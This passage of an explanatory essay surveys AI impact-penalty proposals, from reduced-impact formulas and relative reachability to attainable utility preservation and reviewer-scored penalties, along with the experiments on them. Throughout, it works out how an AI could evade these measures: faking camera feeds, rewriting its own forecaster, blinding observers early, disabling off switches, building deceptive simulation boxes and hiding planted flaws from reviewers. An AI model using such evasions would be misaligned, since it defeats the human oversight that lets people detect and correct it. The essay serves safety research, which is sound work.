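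Armstrong's reply identifies the main advantage of putting the examiner inside the AI. A robot that plans to flood a building has to forecast the flood. If the same forecast determines the penalty, the robot gains nothing by hiding the flood from everyone else. It can lower the penalty only by changing what happens or changing the forecast.

Another commenter pointed out that the AI could change the forecast more crudely, by altering its probability module to give every event a probability of 0. The penalty would then be 0 for any plan, and the AI could optimise the universe. Armstrong had assumed that the AI could not change its components directly, though he accepted that one with manipulators could hack itself. He proposed instead defining the module, P, by its code, so that the penalty is whatever that code would output, even if the AI no longer runs it. An AI considering a rewrite of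 the module would have to score that plan with the original code, which would forecast the takeover that followed.

Armstrong and Levinstein mention a more general argument, that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its future versions are too. They do not find this fully reassuring, partly because the AI may process its evidence before the estimator receives it. For example, if another part of the robot summarises the world and starts leaving out floors, the original code will compare two summaries without floors and find no difference. The definition of the penalty therefore has to cover every step from the raw evidence to the final number.

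If designers freeze the estimator's code, the rest of the AI could become capable enough to plan a takeover that the estimator cannot predict. The commenter who raised the tampering thought frozen code had an advantage, because it would never learn to predict chaotic effects, however capable the rest of the AI became. Armstrong's argument that an AI cannot plan what it cannot foresee works only if the AI uses the same estimator to plan and to calculate the penalty. If designers let the estimator improve along with the AI, they need a way to tell improvement from tampering.

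An AI can also keep its forecasts vague without changing any code, by refusing to investigate what its actions would do.

### Adding readings

The other repair still measures ordinary variables, but a vast number of them. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set every variable to whatever value it wanted. The variables therefore have to reveal the AI's influence before it gets that far. They note in another footnote that the number of groups of worlds grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 266 yes-or-no variables, there are more than 10^80 groups, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

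In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong suggested taking more measurements than there are bits in the AI's source code. He thought Goodhart's law arises mainly because an indicator is much simpler than what it is supposed to measure, though he said a longer list of measurements would not guarantee anything.

If the penalty is D, an extra reading can never lower it. Let a stand for the existing readings and b for a new one, with probabilities p given X and q given not-X. For any value of a,

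|p(a) − q(a)| = |Σ [p(a, b) − q(a, b)]| ≤ Σ |p(a, b) − q(a, b)|,

where both sums run over the values of b. Positive and negative differences can cancel in the first sum but not in the second. Adding up over all values of a and halving the result shows that D for a and b together is at least as large as D for a alone.

Extra readings also make harmless behaviour easier to detect. The table shows D for the original coffee robot. Its camera shows a stain with probability 0.30 if the robot hurries, 0.12 if it walks carefully and 0.10 if it is off. The readings are independent.

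| Number of readings | D if the robot hurries | D if it walks carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

With 10,000 readings, no weight μ makes the robot walk carefully. It hurries if μ is below 1 and does nothing if μ is above 1. Designers who used billions of variables would therefore need a penalty that kept rising after detection became certain, or one based on how much data an examiner needs.

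### A maximum that shrinks as the list grows

Unlike D, Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum difference can fall when designers add a variable.

Suppose the list contains a single bit that is always 1 if the AI is on and 0 if it is off. The largest difference is 1, and so is D. Now add 30 fair coin flips unrelated to the AI. With the AI on, there are 2^30 possible lists, each with a probability of 2^−30, and none of them can occur with the AI off. The largest difference is now 2^−30, or about one in a billion. The list still always shows whether the AI is on, so D is still 1.

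The designers would have to multiply μ by about a billion to restore the original penalty. With a million coin flips, they would have to multiply it by about 10^301,030. Armstrong and Levinstein's advice to use millions or billions of variables therefore undermines their own formula.

Armstrong's rule of penalising the largest deviation at any moment avoids this defect if D measures the deviation at each moment. An uneventful moment has a small D, which does not change the largest one. Designers could treat variables the same way, by calculating D for each one separately and taking the largest. The 30 coin flips would each have a D of 0, and the penalty would stay at 1. But this would miss evidence that appears only when readings are compared with one another.

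### Evidence that appears only in combination

Suppose an office has two lamps on the same switch. If the AI is off, both lamps are on half the time and off the other half. If the AI is on, it rewires them so that exactly one is on, and each lamp is equally likely to be the lit one.

| Lamps | Given X | Given not-X |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both off | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the left one on | 0.5 | 0 |
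| Only the right one on | 0.5 | 0 |

Each lamp is on half the time in both worlds, so D is 0 for either lamp alone, but it is 1 for the two together. A penalty that compares complete lists of values, as Armstrong's does, therefore detects a change that checking the variables one by one would miss.

The same principle can expose fake readings. Suppose two perfect cameras watch the same floor, which has a stain on 10% of days in the baseline. The robot fakes both feeds, choosing each picture independently at random with the correct probability. Each feed alone matches the baseline, but the two disagree on 18% of days, which never happens in the baseline, so D is 0.18. With ten cameras, D is 0.65. To avoid this, the robot has to choose one picture a day and put a matching version on every feed.

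Examining a random sample makes faking harder in another way, because the AI has to fake almost everything. If it fakes 99% of the data in the future slice, there is only a 0.7% chance that 500 randomly chosen pieces will all be fake. But random sampling is a poor way to find evidence that depends on combinations of readings. Suppose the slice contains 10,000 pairs of lamps like the ones above, and an examiner sees 1% of the 20,000 readings. The sample will contain one complete pair on average, but there is a 37% chance that it will contain none, in which case the examiner learns nothing. If each lamp revealed the AI by itself, a single reading would be enough.

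### Faking many observers at once

Faking many observers is harder the more separate they are. Suppose each camera is perfect, nobody spills coffee unless the robot is on, and the robot's attempts to fake a feed each succeed 90% of the time. If any attempt fails, that camera shows a wet floor, which never happens in the baseline, so with n separate cameras D is 1 − 0.9^n. If all the feeds pass through one data link, the robot only has to succeed once.

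| Cameras | D, separate feeds | D, one shared link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Separate feeds also make concealment harder. In the earlier example, the robot gave up 1 point of task score to fake a camera and 3 points to work carefully. If it had to give up a point for each camera, four cameras would be enough to make careful work the better choice, even if every fake were perfect. If 100 cameras shared a link, it could fake them all for 1 point.

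Cameras with separate cables may still have the same weakness. If they are all the same model, the robot might give up 1 point to break into the first and only 0.01 for each of the others. Faking the output of 100 cameras would then take 1.99 points, still less than careful work would take. *The mathematics of reduced impact* therefore calls for varied ways of estimating each quantity as well as a large number of measurements.

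Control engineers have studied the related problem of working out a physical system's state when an attacker controls some of its sensors. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) consider a system that follows known linear equations and has p sensors. The attacker controls a fixed but unknown set of the sensors, or the links that carry their data, and can replace their readings with any values. Fawzi and colleagues prove that recovering the state cannot be guaranteed if half or more of the sensors are corrupted. For almost all such systems, the state can be recovered with up to p/2 − 1 corrupted sensors, rounded up, which is 4 out of 10 or 5 out of 11.

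The proof uses the fact that a system can withstand q corrupted sensors only if any two different states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors and the attacker corrupts half of those to match the other state. Then q sensors indicate one state and q indicate the other, and there is no way to tell from the readings which group is uncorrupted.

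Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that recovery is sometimes possible when more than half of the sensors are corrupted. The method calculates a candidate state for each possible set of corrupted sensors and looks for a value that appears more than once. Suppose there are five cameras, each able to determine the state by itself, and three are corrupted. The two uncorrupted cameras both give the true state. If the three corrupted ones give three different answers, the true state is the only one that appears more than once. But if they agree on a false state, it appears three times and the true one only twice. The method therefore helps against attackers who do not coordinate their false readings, but a capable AI probably would coordinate them.

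Designers of an impact penalty have an easier problem, because they only need to know whether the readings differ from the baseline, not what happened to the floor. If nobody spills coffee without the robot, five perfect cameras will all show a clean floor in the baseline. If the robot spills coffee and fakes the images from four cameras, the fifth still shows a stain and D is 1, so the robot has to fake all five to hide the spill. The designers would lose this advantage if they combined the cameras by majority vote before calculating D, because the robot would then need to fake only three.

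Even a long list of variables can fail if something worthless satisfies its definitions. Armstrong gives an example in *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist* (2014), in which designers require an AI to keep the world's stock markets running. The AI causes the destruction it would have caused anyway, but builds a system that technically counts as the stock markets.

Armstrong's remedy is a module that the AI has no reason to fool. It uses the AI's own forecasts to check whether stock markets would keep running if the module had no effect, and turns the AI off if they would not. The designers set up the AI's goals so that it also acts as if the module had no effect, so it gains nothing by building a fake market. Armstrong warns that the module works only as a final test. If designers kept revising the AI until it passed, they would select for AIs that keep stock markets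 running, and many dangerous AIs would do that too.

Designers of an impact penalty could apply the same idea by leaving some variables out of R and giving them to such a module. The AI would have no reason to fake those variables, but the designers could not keep using them to test revised versions.

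## Measures of impact that use no observer

Two proposals from 2018 and 2019 measure what the AI can still do, without using any readings. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer bring about a future in which the vase is whole, whether or not anyone saw it break. A penalty on lost abilities therefore seems to give the AI no reason to interfere with witnesses.

### Counting the states an AI can still reach

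Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with how easily the AI can get from one state of the world to another. If it needs N steps to get from state x to state y, the reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E(γ^N),

where the maximum is over everything the AI could do, E is the average, and γ (gamma) is a discount of at most 1. When γ is 1, R is the AI's best chance of ever reaching y. When γ is 0.99, each extra step lowers R by 1%.

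A penalty on how hard it is to return to the baseline would hit its maximum as soon as the AI did anything irreversible. An AI that had broken one vase would lose nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead counts all the states that the AI has made harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x.

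For example, an office with three vases, each whole or broken, has eight possible states. The robot can break vases but not mend them, and γ is 1. With every vase whole, it can reach all eight states. Breaking one vase leaves four, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two raises it to 0.75, and breaking all three to 0.875.

Each broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before. In an office with a hundred vases, breaking the first ten would bring the penalty to 0.999, and breaking the other ninety would add less than 0.001. Like D, this measure gives an AI that has already done a lot of damage little reason to stop.

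Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in small gridworlds. In one, an agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where the box would stay for good, or more slowly by pushing it to the side. Both moves were irreversible, so a penalty for being unable to return was the same for both, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With a relative reachability penalty, it took the slower route.

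Another test produced the offsetting that critics had imagined. A conveyor belt carried a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earned a reward for taking the vase off the belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, agents with a discounted reachability penalty took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back to break. They did not put it back when the penalty compared each action with doing nothing at that step.

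### Counting the goals an AI could still achieve

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, have the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include what the designers really want. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the AI could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then did its best at goal i. The penalty for action a is

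Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The AI's reward is its task reward minus λ times this penalty.

For the three vases, suppose each goal is worth one point if a particular vase is whole at the end of the day. Breaking one vase then has a penalty of 1/3, and breaking all three has a penalty of 1. The vases count equally, unlike under relative reachability.

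The method relies on different goals sharing needs. Damaging a factory's equipment, for example, interferes with making every kind of product, including the one its owners turn out to want. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds.

Dividing by the AI's total ability also made λ easier to set. Reaching the target square ended the episode, and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so finishing the task had a penalty of exactly 1, and the agent never finished if λ was above 1. Designers could start there and lower λ until the agent became useful. Armstrong and Levinstein's μ has no such starting value, though λ wouldn't have one either for an AI whose task doesn't end its own activity.

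Relative reachability counts only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation also counts gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an AI about to be switched off can keep its abilities by preventing the shutdown. In their test, the agent penalised for both gains and losses left its off switch alone, while agents penalised only for losses, including one using relative reachability, disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when the baseline was a world in which the agent never acted. They warn, however, that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making improvements.

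### Whether disabling a camera counts

Neither formula uses camera readings, so faking a feed does not reduce the penalty for breaking a vase. Whether the tampering itself is penalized depends on how it affects the robot's abilities.

Suppose the office camera can be working, showing old footage, or smashed. The robot can switch it between the first two states at any time, but nobody can repair a smashed camera. There are three auxiliary goals, each worth one point: the camera is working at closing time, the letters have arrived, and the floor is clean at closing time. The table leaves out the division by total ability.

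| What the robot does | Relative reachability, γ = 1 | Change in attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plays old footage on a quiet day | 0 | 0 |
| Plays old footage just before a guard would see a stain and switch the robot off | 0 | 3 |
| Smashes the camera | 0.67 | 1 |

When no one is about to switch the robot off, playing old footage doesn't change its ability to achieve the three goals, because it can restore the live feed and could have faked the feed later anyway. If a guard is about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve any of the goals, while faking the feed preserves its ability to achieve all of them. Attainable utility preservation penalizes that gain, but relative reachability ignores it because it penalizes only losses.

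The AI has to look far enough ahead to detect this. One step before the guard arrives, a robot that has done nothing can still fake the feed on the next step, so faking it now appears to leave the robot's abilities almost unchanged. The simplest version of attainable utility preservation failed the off-switch test for this reason. With the discount that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch could receive a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would have given 250. Their planning agents solved the problem by simulating several steps of inaction after each action.

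A robot that plans further ahead can still avoid a penalty under both measures by tampering early. If it plays old footage before it has spilled anything, the penalty is 0, and no guard comes when it spills coffee later. With a working camera, the guard would have seen the spill and switched the robot off, leaving it unable to reach other states or achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Both measures count that loss as a large impact, so the robot does better by blinding the camera first.

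None of Turner's five gridworlds tests this, because none contains an observer that reacts to the agent's actions. Designers could calculate the penalty as if nobody ever switched the agent off, but attainable utility preservation would then no longer discourage the agent from disabling its off switch.

Both measures also track what an action prevents the agent from doing later, not what people can do, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out. For example, if a robot changed the camera's password to one that only the robot knew, the guards could no longer see the office. The penalty would still be 0, because the robot could reach every state it could reach before.

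Naiff and Goel report that an AI can also evade a penalty on gaining abilities by building a second AI that it doesn't control. For example, a second robot that kept the guards out of the camera room would add nothing to the first robot's own abilities. Building a second AI doesn't evade a penalty on losing abilities.

### Changes the AI cannot perceive

Both measures can only compare states that the AI's description of the world distinguishes. Krakovna gives the example of poisonous gas in a room. If the robot's description covers the furniture, the floor and the people but not the air, it describes the room the same way with or without the gas. Releasing the gas would then not change the measured reachability of any state or the robot's measured ability to achieve any auxiliary goal. The resulting illness would count only if the robot could predict it, which is difficult without representing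 the gas.

A more detailed description has the opposite problem, because most of the detail is irrelevant. Krakovna expects details such as the positions of air molecules to dominate impact measures, and random auxiliary goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of those molecules.

Suppose a room contains one vase and 30 air molecules, and each molecule is randomly assigned to the left or right half of the room at every step. With γ at 0.99, the AI's reachability for almost any exact state is about one in ten million, because it has to wait for all 30 molecules to be in the right halves at once. Breaking the vase makes half of the states unreachable, but the penalty is only about 0.00000005, compared with about 0.5 without the molecules. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum difference shrank similarly when designers added coin flips to the list of variables.

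Limiting what the AI perceives would remove the molecules from consideration. But people can't see many poisonous gases either, so Krakovna does not want to limit the AI's perception to a human level.

Researchers have often defined the auxiliary goals on what the agent observes. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), the earlier gridworld experiments used random goals defined over the agent's observations. For SafeLife, a larger game in which side effects spread over time, the paper used a single auxiliary goal. While the agent explored at random, a program learned to compress the agent's view of the board into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. This avoided choosing the goal by hand, but the goal could only reflect differences that the compression preserved.

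Goals defined on observations have a further weakness if the AI can fake its own input. Suppose one of the coffee robot's auxiliary goals is to see a clean floor. A robot that can play old footage into its own camera can always achieve this goal, even in a flooded building, so flooding the building doesn't change its ability to achieve it. Being able to play the footage is enough to avoid the penalty, even if the robot never does so. Naiff and Goel rule out this problem in a footnote by assuming that the agent doesn't tamper with its own model of the world.

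### Whether the description needs human values

Somebody has to decide to include the gas in the description but not the molecules. Some researchers conclude that impact measures save very little work, because if designers have to teach the AI which differences people care about, they could instead teach it what people value and do without the impact penalty.

Krakovna accepts that an impact measure may rely somewhat on human values, as long as it is easier to build than a full account of those values. One method she mentions is to infer people's preferences from the initial state of the AI's environment. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that someone has been avoiding it. Another option is to choose auxiliary goals from a wide range of things people care about.

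Turner and colleagues similarly suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make products with factory equipment, and keeping all three as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The agent would then avoid breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment without a list of forbidden actions. They only speculate that a small set of such goals would be enough when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

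Telling states apart requires less judgement than ranking them. A designer who adds the concentration of a gas to the state description doesn't have to decide how many late deliveries would justify a leak. But the designer has to know that the gas matters, so this doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of. Weighting the states requires still more judgement. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring back a human observer whom the AI might mislead.

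### Comparing what future tests would show

A compromise is to compare two states by everything that anyone could later find out about them. Old footage hides a stain from someone watching the screen, but anyone who walks into the office can still see it.

This idea appears in a forum discussion of a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when the cameras mislead people. One participant proposed a way to measure the distance between the AI's picture of the world and a person's. An adversary applies the same series of actions to both pictures, choosing the actions to make the resulting predictions about future observations differ as much as possible.

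The same calculation can compare the world containing the AI, s, with the baseline, s′:

d(s, s′) = max Σ γ^t D_t.

The maximum is over all plans of action, and D_t is the total variation distance between the readings the two worlds would produce t steps into the plan. A plan can include any test, such as turning the camera, lifting a rug or sampling the air.

This distance treats the gas and the air molecules differently without a list of relevant variables. An air sample would reveal the gas, so releasing it is penalized. The exact positions of the molecules are equally unpredictable in both worlds, so measuring them would not help anyone tell the worlds apart.

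Another participant replied with a harder case, in which the AI connects every sensor and control to a box that simulates the normal world. Whatever action the examiner chooses, the box calculates what would have happened in that world and sends back the matching observations. The distance is then 0, whatever condition the real world is in.

Most fakes are much less complete than this.

| Fake | A test that exposes it |
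|---|---|
| A frozen picture | Watch the clock on the wall |
| Old footage | Wave at the camera |
| A simulated picture that responds to movement | Go into the office and touch the floor |
| A simulation connected to every sensor and control | None |

To survive every test, a fake has to respond correctly to actions that nobody has chosen yet, prevent any test from bypassing it, and keep working over time. If something in the real world had a 1% chance each day of breaking the box and revealing the deception, waiting a year would expose it with a probability of 97%. If a second AI guarded the box and cut the daily chance to one in a million, that probability would fall to 0.04%.

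The two participants did not settle whether the distance would detect such a box before the AI finished building it. The one who proposed the distance hoped that it would, because a short series of actions could sabotage an incomplete box so that it produced bizarre observations that would never occur in the normal world. The other doubted that this would always work. The AI might first build a machine that blocked any action without the right code, which would prevent the sabotage. Almost every ordinary state might also be a few actions away from bizarre observations, in which case the test would flag almost every ordinary state.

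The distance may be too strict for an impact penalty, because an examiner who could use any test would, like the ideal examiner, nearly always find the AI. The designers would have to limit the tests, perhaps to those a team of inspectors could carry out in a day. They would then be choosing an observer again, although an observer who can move around and investigate is much harder to fool than a fixed camera.

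### A penalty made from reviewers' scores

A recent extension of attainable utility preservation replaces its auxiliary goals with scores. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that the original method requires designers to calculate how well an AI could achieve each auxiliary goal, which is impractical for a language model. In their version, a set of overseers scores each proposed action, and an overseer can be a smaller model, a simple rule or anything else that produces a number. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a safe fallback action, the penalty is

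Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The system chooses the action with the highest task score minus λΔ. It also adjusts λ as it goes along:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.3, λ rises by 0.27 after a harmful action and falls by 0.03 after a harmless one. These changes cancel out when one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that, under their assumptions, the average loss after many steps is at most α plus a term that shrinks towards 0, even if an adversary chooses the situations. Adjusting λ this way largely avoids the problem of choosing a weight in advance.

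The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the researchers had secretly told the agent to insert. Ten reviewers using a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The fallback was the patch that took the least work.

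| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but with a target of 10%, the gain in problems solved was only about a fifth of what the most thorough patches offered. In one of two text-based games with moral choices, violations occurred in 10.9% of steps with a target of 10%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty.

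The reviewers who score the patches are also observers, and a disguised patch can fool them. If a harmful patch is worth 0.5 more than the fallback and differs from it by 2 in total score, any λ of at least 0.25 blocks it. If a disguise cuts the difference to 0.1, λ must be at least 5. If the reviewers give the harmful patch the same scores as the fallback, no value of λ blocks it. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every action other than the fallback has a Δ above 0.

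Because Δ counts differences in both directions, it also penalises a patch that the reviewers like better than the fallback. An agent optimising for a low penalty would make its patch look exactly as mediocre as the fallback, much as the coffee robot reproduced the baseline's rate of stains. The agent in the experiment followed an instruction to insert flaws and wasn't trained to lower the penalty, so the results don't show how well the reviewers would resist an agent that was.

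Whoever records the loss is also an observer. In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained a planted flaw. If an agent could hide half of its flaws from the record, λ would settle at a value where the recorded rate was 10% and the true rate was 20%. If it hid all of them, λ would fall to 0 and the true rate would return to 55%. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the record average out, but that errors chosen by an adversary can leave a permanent bias. They also acknowledge that the true loss is rarely available in many real settings, and that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

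### A penalty for failed tests

The favours experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* also measured side effects with an instrument. Under the agents' instructions, everyone in the team channel would lose 10 points for each test that an absent team's software failed. This penalty made favours less harmful but less common.

The penalty looks better when the safe favours are counted separately. Each condition had 200 tasks, and every task had a harmful solution and a safe one.

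| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for failed tests | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report tracing each failure to its cause | 174 | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, the agents did fewer favours overall but more safe ones. In one case, an agent added a separate setting for the team that had asked for help and left the shared setting alone. The penalty also discouraged a harmless change in another case. The agent had made the change without the penalty, but with it only endorsed the proposal and left the work to an administrator who was unavailable.

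Telling the agents what their earlier changes had broken, without deducting points, prevented almost as much harm as the penalty did and led to 31 more safe favours. These results come from one model, GPT-6-Luna, and 20 runs per condition.

The agents could not edit the absent teams' tests, so the only ways to avoid the penalty were to do less or to work more carefully. An agent with access to the tests could also have avoided the penalty by editing them, but the experiment did not measure this.
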